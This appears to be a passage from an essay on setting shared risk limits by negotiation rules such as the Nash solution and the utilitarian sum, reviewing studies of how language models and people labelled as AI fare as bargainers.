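An even split gives two people dividing money an obvious point to agree on, but a risk limit applies to everyone at once and can't be divided. The parties could meet halfway between their demands, but there may be more than one way to calculate the midpoint. If the company wants to allow a 1 in 100 chance of a major blackout each year and the residents 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which is close to the company's demand. On the logarithmic scale that engineers often use for risks, the midpoint is 1 in 1,000. Each side would have a reasonable argument for the midpoint it prefers, as climate delegates do when they choose a starting date for counting emissions.

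Laboratory bargainers could also nearly always find a division that left them all better off than their fallbacks. When the potential harms are serious, there may be no such agreement. Some residents might believe that the system could kill them, and prefer having no system to having one under any limit the company could work with. Every possible agreement would then leave someone no better off than the fallback, so the Nash solution could not select one. The consent rules can handle this case because they allow for no option passing.

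Finally, bargainers in a laboratory can refuse a deal, but most people affected by a specification won't be able to. The judgments of people with no stake are therefore more relevant evidence than the choices of bargainers. But people who have a side tend to judge fairness in its favour, as the students in the mock lawsuit did, so a town might approve of a formula in the abstract and turn against it once people know who lives near the substation.

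### When AI systems do the bargaining

Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI system could simulate the negotiation itself. Moore and colleagues found that when the Nash and sum rules favored different proposals, a 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the Nash proposal in 63 of 72 answers and never chose the one with the largest sum. But when both rules favored the same proposal, it chose that proposal in only 16 of 40 cases, so its choices didn't consistently match the Nash formula.

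That model is long out of date, and newer studies mostly measure something else. *GT-HarmBench* covers 15 newer models but scores them mainly on the utilitarian sum, because the rules rarely give different results. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models that discussed moral dilemmas in groups became more likely to accept harmful acts that raise total welfare. A simulated discussion might therefore favour the utilitarian sum more than a single model would.

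Models that bargain with each other also miss a lot of possible gains. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models acted as buyers and sellers, and the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, realised 54% of the available joint gain on average. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model represent three groups that all had to approve a plan. The copies reached a deal that helped everybody in 6 of 60 games, and in 31 when the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. These results show how well models bargain, but not whether the people they represent would consider the deals fair.

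People may also treat a negotiator differently if they think it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 participants divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Others left them out of slightly more deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. The gap was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person, so a stakeholder who sends an AI agent to negotiate a specification might get worse terms.

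In this experiment, the AI is a party to the bargain. People might trust an AI system more or less as an arbiter with no stake in the outcome than as a competitor for points. Researchers could test this by showing people the same specification and telling some that negotiators had agreed on it, others that a formula had produced it, and others that an AI system had chosen it. Telling participants what each side stood to gain would also test scale invariance.
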